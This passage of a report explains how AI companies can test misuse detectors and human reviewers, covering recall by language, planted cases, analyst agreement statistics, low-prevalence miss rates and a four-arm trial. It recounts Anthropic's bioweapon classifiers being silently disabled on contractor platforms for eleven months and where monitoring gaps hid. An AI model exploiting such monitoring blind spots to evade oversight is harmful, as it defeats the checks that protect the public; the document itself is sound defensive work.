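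Overall recall can also be high when the detector fails in one language. Suppose 180 of the 200 planted cases were in English and 20 were in Bengali, and the detector caught 171 of the English cases but only 9 of the Bengali ones. Overall recall is still 90%, but it is 95% in English and 45% in Bengali. With only 20 cases, the interval for Bengali runs from about 26% to 66%. The company should plant more Bengali cases than the language's share of traffic would call for, then weight the results by how common each language is. Native speakers should write some of the Bengali cases, because translated English requests may not resemble what Bengali speakers type.

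False positives can also fall mainly on certain groups, such as security researchers, chemists and crime novelists. The company should compare the share of harmless users it wrongly flags in each group. Precision would be misleading again, because one group may contain more abusers. Companies usually don't know a user's ethnicity or religion, and asking would be intrusive. They can instead write the same harmless message in several dialects and check whether the detector's scores differ. If a company compares 20 groups, it should expect about one to look unusual by chance, so it should repeat the test before changing the detector.

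### Eleven months without a classifier

All of these tests assume that the detector is running. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of the vendors could not have screened out the kind of attacker the classifiers were supposed to stop.

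A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. No flags reached any reviewer, so a classifier with 95% recall in tests had a recall of zero. Anyone who checked only the flags would have seen the same thing if 50,000 people had never asked about anything dangerous.

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people had sent and flag harmful biology. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations touched on research that could be used for good or harm.

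A scan by a model was the only practical way to start, because reading 133 million exchanges at five minutes each would take 11 million hours. But staff checked only what the model had selected, so their review can't show what it missed. The red-teaming exercises could help with that, because their deliberate attempts to get dangerous biology are much like planted cases. Anthropic could count how many of those attempts Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

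Reading 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts was also not enough. Even if none of the 30 was real misuse, about 34 of the 378 could have been. Anthropic said an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, so these transcripts were a natural place for an attacker to hide. Reading the other 348 would have taken about 29 hours at five minutes each.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes that serious help with a weapon takes repeated use over weeks. Mowshowitz agrees that repeated use is more dangerous but thinks a single exchange could be enough for an attacker who is stuck on one problem. Anthropic did say the failure meant there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its assessment of the risk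 in February from very low to low.

### Checking the whole route

A routine end-to-end check could have revealed this gap within a day. On every platform, software would regularly do the following:

1. Send an obviously forbidden request from an ordinary user's account.
2. Confirm that the classifier blocks the answer.
3. Confirm that the log records the flag.
4. Confirm that the case arrives in the reviewers' queue.
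5. Alert an engineer if any of these steps fails.

The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recommends test requests like these, and says a company should treat a defence as broken as soon as one gets through. The requests can be easy to detect, because they test whether the detector is running, not how good it is. The post also recommends keeping logging separate from blocking, so that turning off one leaves the other on.

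Counting flags might have been enough. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, the classifiers would have flagged about 200 a day. The rate for contractors could have been quite different, but zero flags for eleven months should have made somebody suspicious.

Training-data filters also need such checks. Anthropic's filters for keeping certain transcripts of Claude misbehaving out of its training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and staff found out only while investigating odd behaviour in a new model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls that should stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those would prevent some failures, but the company would still need to test whether the controls work.

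An end-to-end check covers only the routes somebody remembered to include. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out while the classifiers were still off, and it had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company therefore needs a complete list of the ways people can reach its models, which it could compile from billing and server records instead of each team's memory.

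## How to test an analyst

Many tests of a detector treat analysts' verdicts as the right answers, so a company also needs to know how often its analysts are right. Seniority and confidence are poor guides to accuracy. The bail judges who beat the algorithm had about as much experience as the others, and neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted which security analysts could explain an alarm correctly. The company therefore has to give its analysts test cases and record how many they get right.

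### The same case twice

The easiest test is to show an analyst a case they decided some weeks ago, with the memorable details changed, and check whether they reach the same verdict. The company doesn't need to know the right answer, because an analyst who bans a user in March and clears the same conversation in May, under the same policy, must have been wrong once. The company can also give one case to two analysts separately and compare their verdicts.

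Simple agreement rates look too good when most cases are harmless. Suppose two analysts each flag 10% of cases and agree on 90%. If they flagged cases at random, they would both flag 1% and both clear 81%, so they would agree on 82% by luck. A statistic called kappa removes this lucky agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts review the same 100 cases. Both flag the same five, and each flags another five that the other clears, so when one flags a case, the other does so only half the time. They agree on 90 cases, but with each flagging 10% of cases, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

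An analyst who clears everybody is perfectly consistent and useless. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index deals with this by also measuring how well a judge separates different cases. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed it for jobs in which nobody knows the right answers. The judge rates each case at least twice, and the index is:

index = variation between different cases ÷ variation between repeat ratings of the same case

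Both kinds of variation are mean squares, as in a standard analysis of variance. Suppose two analysts each rate the risk of three cases from 0 to 100, twice:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Between cases | Between repeats | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 8, 12 | 48, 52 | 88, 92 | 3,200 | 8 | 400 |
| Second analyst | 20, 40 | 40, 60 | 60, 80 | 800 | 200 | 4 |

On average, both analysts rank the cases in the same order. But the second analyst's ratings vary so much that case A can get the same score one day as case B gets on another.

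A high index doesn't prove that an analyst is accurate. Someone who rated conversations by the number of swear words would also get a high one. When researchers tried the index on tasks with known answers, it ranked people only roughly in order of skill. Its correlation with accuracy was about .68 for 12 golfers putting at a target and about .46 for 20 students doing mental arithmetic.

*Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception* (Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins) applied the index to qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students who rated the risk of flying in various weather conditions. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flight experience. Experience may have taught the pilots little about this task, or the index may have failed to detect what they had learned, and it is hard to tell which without right answers to compare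 the ratings with. So while a low index is a good reason to worry about an analyst, a high one is not a good reason to stop worrying.

### Planted cases in ordinary work

The company can measure an analyst's accuracy by planting cases with known answers in their queue, as it does for detectors. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did this at a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. The scans had invented names and histories, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a plant. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers.

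Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed only 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were found by all six readers. An AI company that tested its analysts in a training room could therefore get much better results than the analysts achieve at their desks.

The radiologists had agreed to take part, so they knew some scans would be planted but not which ones. The hospital revealed that a scan was planted only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. An AI company could use its confidential list of test accounts in the same way.

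Each radiologist saw about eight planted scans, which is enough to assess a department but not individual radiologists. To distinguish reliably between an analyst who catches 90% of misuse and one who catches 75%, a company needs about 100 planted misuse cases per analyst. At two a week, that takes about a year. The company should then test the best performers again, because a good year may be partly luck and, as Larrick and Feiler emphasise, true expertise is reproducible.

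### Missing what is rare

Evans and colleagues think their radiologists missed more cancers in ordinary work because cancer is rare there. Only about 1% of the scans showed it, even counting the planted ones, compared with 50% in the later session. The two settings differed in other ways too, but the result fits a large body of research that began in 2005 with laboratory experiments by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, in which people looked for tools in artificial X-ray images of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

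People might miss rare targets because they become worse at recognising them, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ detectably from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts. Still, this is fairly good news for a company, because it is easier to change an analyst's threshold than to improve their ability to recognise misuse.

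The rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst whose queue is full of scams might similarly overlook the one user a year who asks about nerve agents.

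Adding analysts doesn't always help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting favours the answer that analysts are more likely to give, even when it is wrong. If three analysts each independently miss 20% of misuse, their majority misses about 10%, but if each misses 60%, their majority misses about 65%.

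Rarity can also make people stricter when they never learn whether they were right. In experiments that David Levari and colleagues published in 2018, people who saw fewer and fewer unethical research proposals began to reject proposals they would have accepted earlier. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback determines which way people drift. An analyst who keeps hearing that cases were harmless learns that misuse is rare and becomes reluctant to report it, while an analyst who hears nothing may start to wonder whether they are being too lenient. Reviewers at AI companies often get no feedback, so a company shouldn't assume that their main problem is missing misuse.

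### Imaginary guns in real suitcases

Airports have tested security officers with planted cases for many years. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. An officer who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. At many airports, European rules require officers who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening.

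Officers usually find 80 to 90% of the projected threats, but this may exaggerate how well they would do with real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 officers to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. About 34% had a visual flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. An officer who learned to look for the flaws could score very well and still miss real threats.

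Screeners have sometimes done much worse in undercover tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of targets. Those tests covered whole American checkpoints, and the testers were trying hard to get things through, so the figure isn't directly comparable with a European airport's projection scores. But it is a good reason to use undercover tests as well as projection.

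Incomplete records can also make the scores misleading. GAO (2016) told the Transportation Security Administration, which runs American checkpoints, to collect complete projection results from every airport and analyse them nationally. An AI company that hires reviewers through several outside firms should do the same across those firms, because any missing results may be from the worst one.

Projected threats may improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 25 of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in another 50 displays with a T and gave feedback on those, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no extra false alarms.

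In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. The benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted displays, and there was little sign of a benefit for a letter that never appeared in them. If a company planted only bomb threats, its analysts might therefore get better at finding bomb threats and nothing else. The benefit may also be smaller in real work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

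### From suitcases to conversations

Most of these experiments involved looking for an object in a picture. A reviewer often already has the flagged passage and has to decide what it means, so failing to look in the right place is less of a problem, except in very long conversations. The shift in threshold seems more likely to carry over to reviewers, because it affects how people interpret ambiguous evidence once they have found it.

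If so, good detectors help analysts pay attention and save them time. In the earlier example with invented numbers, fewer than 1% of the first detector's flags were real misuse, but a second detector raised this to 15%. Analysts reading the second queue should be less likely to assume that everything is harmless.

But the mix of cases can cause other mistakes. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify pictures of galaxies that a computer model had passed on as too difficult. People who received mostly one type of galaxy made more mistakes on that type than people who received a balanced mix. They may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt correct answers. This was an exploratory finding about galaxies, but it suggests testing analysts on the mix of cases that their own detector sends them, and retesting them whenever that mix changes.

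Planted conversations can look artificial. The account may be a day old with no payment history, and the messages may have unusually tidy spelling. To make the plants more realistic, testers can use their accounts normally for several weeks before staging misuse. The company can also ask analysts afterwards which cases they think were plants. If they guess much better than chance, their scores probably overstate how well they handle real misuse.

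### Asking for a probability

A verdict of "ban" or "clear" hides how sure the analyst was and how much evidence they require. It is more informative to ask for the probability that a case is misuse. The company can then score the answer by a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Analysts can be scored by the squared difference between the probability of misuse they report and the outcome, which is 1 for misuse and 0 for a harmless case. Lower scores are better. An analyst who says 80% gets 0.04 if the case is misuse and 0.64 if it isn't. This rule encourages honesty, because an analyst who believes the probability is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain of misuse.

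An average score means little without a comparison. If 15% of a queue is misuse, an analyst who says "15%" every time will average 0.1275 without reading anything. A score of 0.10 is about 22% better than that. The average is almost useless when misuse is very rare, because at one case in 1,000 an analyst who always says "0%" gets a near-perfect 0.001. The company should plant enough misuse to make the test meaningful, and count misses separately.

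The company should also check calibration by grouping similar forecasts and comparing them with the outcomes. If half of the cases that an analyst rates at about 30% are misuse, the analyst is underestimating the danger, and the company can correct the forecasts with a formula, as Mandel and Barnes did. But an analyst who says "15%" for every case is perfectly calibrated if 15% of all cases are misuse, so calibration is useful only in an analyst who can also distinguish misuse from legitimate use.

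When Epping and colleagues asked people labelling blood cells on a commercial platform for probabilities, the labellers missed fewer cancerous cells. Recalibrating the group's averages improved the results substantially.

### A trial with four arms

Even an accurate analyst may add nothing if the detector would have made the same decisions. The way to find out is to divide comparable cases at random between four ways of deciding:

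- The detector decides alone.
- An analyst decides without seeing the detector's score.
- An analyst sees the score and then decides.
- A statistical model of the analysts decides, after learning to imitate their past verdicts as Goldberg's formulas imitated his psychologists.

The fourth arm shows whether the company needs analysts to keep reviewing cases or only needs the policy implicit in their past decisions. The model in this arm must learn that policy from earlier cases that aren't in the trial.

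The analysts and the detector should start with the same conversation and account history. If analysts can also call a customer or look up a contract, the trial will measure the combined value of that information and their judgment. To separate the two, the company can rerun the detector with the facts the analysts find. The company should also set a sensible threshold for the detector before the trial.

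To avoid putting users at risk, the company can record each arm's verdict but let its normal procedure decide what happens to the account. To determine the right answers, it can use planted cases, outside confirmation where it exists, and a panel that judges the remaining cases without knowing what any arm decided. The panel should not be the only source, because its members may share the analysts' misconceptions.

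Suppose each arm gets 1,000 cases, of which 150 are misuse. As in one of the earlier examples, a miss costs 1,000, a wrongful ban costs 200 and a review costs 1. The results, again invented, might be:

| Who decides | Misuse missed | Harmless users banned | Cost of mistakes | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 30 | 85 | 47,000 | 0 | 47,000 |
| Analyst alone | 36 | 60 | 48,000 | 1,000 | 49,000 |
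| Analyst shown the score | 27 | 50 | 37,000 | 1,000 | 38,000 |
| Model of the analysts | 33 | 55 | 44,000 | 0 | 44,000 |

Analysts working alone are slightly worse than the detector here, but analysts who see its score are the best of the four. If the result is real, the company should keep the analysts and show them the score.

With only 1,000 cases in each arm, though, these gaps could easily be due to chance. About 10,000 in each would be enough to rule that out. At five minutes per case, the two arms with analysts would take roughly 1,700 hours, or three and a half days for the team of 60 in the earlier example. The panel would need additional time. The company should spread the cases over many analysts so that the result doesn't depend on two or three unusually good ones.

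### Scoring the overrides

A total can hide good and bad habits that partly cancel out. In the third arm, the company should therefore record every override and the reason for it. Suppose the analysts went against the detector 70 times:

| What the analyst did | Right | Wrong | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared a flagged user after checking a fact | 29 | 1 | 4,800 |
| Cleared a flagged user on a general impression | 16 | 5 | −1,800 |
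| Banned a user whom the detector had cleared | 9 | 10 | 7,000 |

When the analysts cleared someone on a general impression, they were right in 16 of 21 cases. Those decisions still did more harm than good, because each abuser they let go did five times as much harm as a wrongful ban. The bans they added were their most valuable decisions, even though more than half were wrong. The company could keep the first and third kinds of override and stop allowing the second. Recording the reasons in this way would let it tell true "broken legs" from general impressions.

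Counting only one kind of mistake would be misleading. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The first reader had also missed 32 of these, and AI had flagged the other 13, but the second reader dismissed them. A fair judgment of whether to forbid dismissals requires weighing those 13 cancers against the number of healthy women whom the second reader spared from further tests by dismissing false alarms.

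Examining only disagreements takes less work. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) suggests sending a case to additional people when a confident language model and a human rater disagree. This is a good way to score overrides, but it misses mistakes that the person and the model share.

### When to keep the analyst

The company should decide before the trial which results would change its mind. Analysts should stay in a queue if one of the arms with analysts has the lowest total cost, the gap is too big to be due to luck, and a second trial gives a similar result. If analysts do best without the score, the company should hide it from them.

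If the model of the analysts does as well as they do, it can take over the routine verdicts. The company would still need people to judge a sample of new cases, because a model built from last year's verdicts has no data on new scams. If the detector does best alone, routine review wastes time and exposes private conversations without improving the verdicts.

A result applies only to the queue that the company tested. Analysts who add a lot in a fraud queue may add nothing in a biology queue. No company could run this trial on its ability to predict murders, because it would have far too few cases to measure it. It could still usefully test whether analysts agree about threats and apply the written criteria correctly, but this wouldn't show whether they can predict murders.

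### Feedback, fatigue and distress

The same planted cases can give analysts quick feedback, which real misuse seldom does. In a study by Epping and colleagues, 20% of the cells people had to classify were cancerous. People missed fewer of these when half of their feedback cases were cancerous than when only 20% were. An AI company could likewise make half of its feedback cases misuse. It should measure accuracy on a separate set without feedback, because analysts may remember the answers or become too quick to label cases as misuse.

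To test whether training helps, the company can train a random half of its analysts first and compare the two halves on new planted cases a month later. If it trained everyone at once, it couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the training or from easier cases.

The company can also use planted cases to find out when analysts get tired, if it spreads the cases randomly over the working day. Suppose analysts catch 88% of planted misuse in the first two hours of a shift and 74% in the last two. Shorter shifts or a change of task might then improve accuracy more than another training course. Becker and colleagues suggest using planted targets in this way to identify when a searcher needs a break.

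Some of the material is distressing as well as tiring. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. A person who reads about child abuse all day may become numb to it or start to see it everywhere, and either change could shift their threshold. But a company shouldn't wait for scores to fall before it helps, since someone can suffer badly and still do accurate work. It should limit the time people spend on the worst material and let them change queues without penalty. It should also plant no more of that material than the test requires.

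As of December 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a trial like this one, or even a figure for how often its reviewers agree with each other. The closest thing to it is Anthropic's check of its conversation summaries, in which staff evaluated the software but were not evaluated themselves. Companies may worry that publishing reviewers' weaknesses would help attackers, and the American government restricts its airport projection results for similar reasons. But a company could publish a kappa, an overall miss rate and the share of overrides that were right without revealing which disguises get past reviewers.
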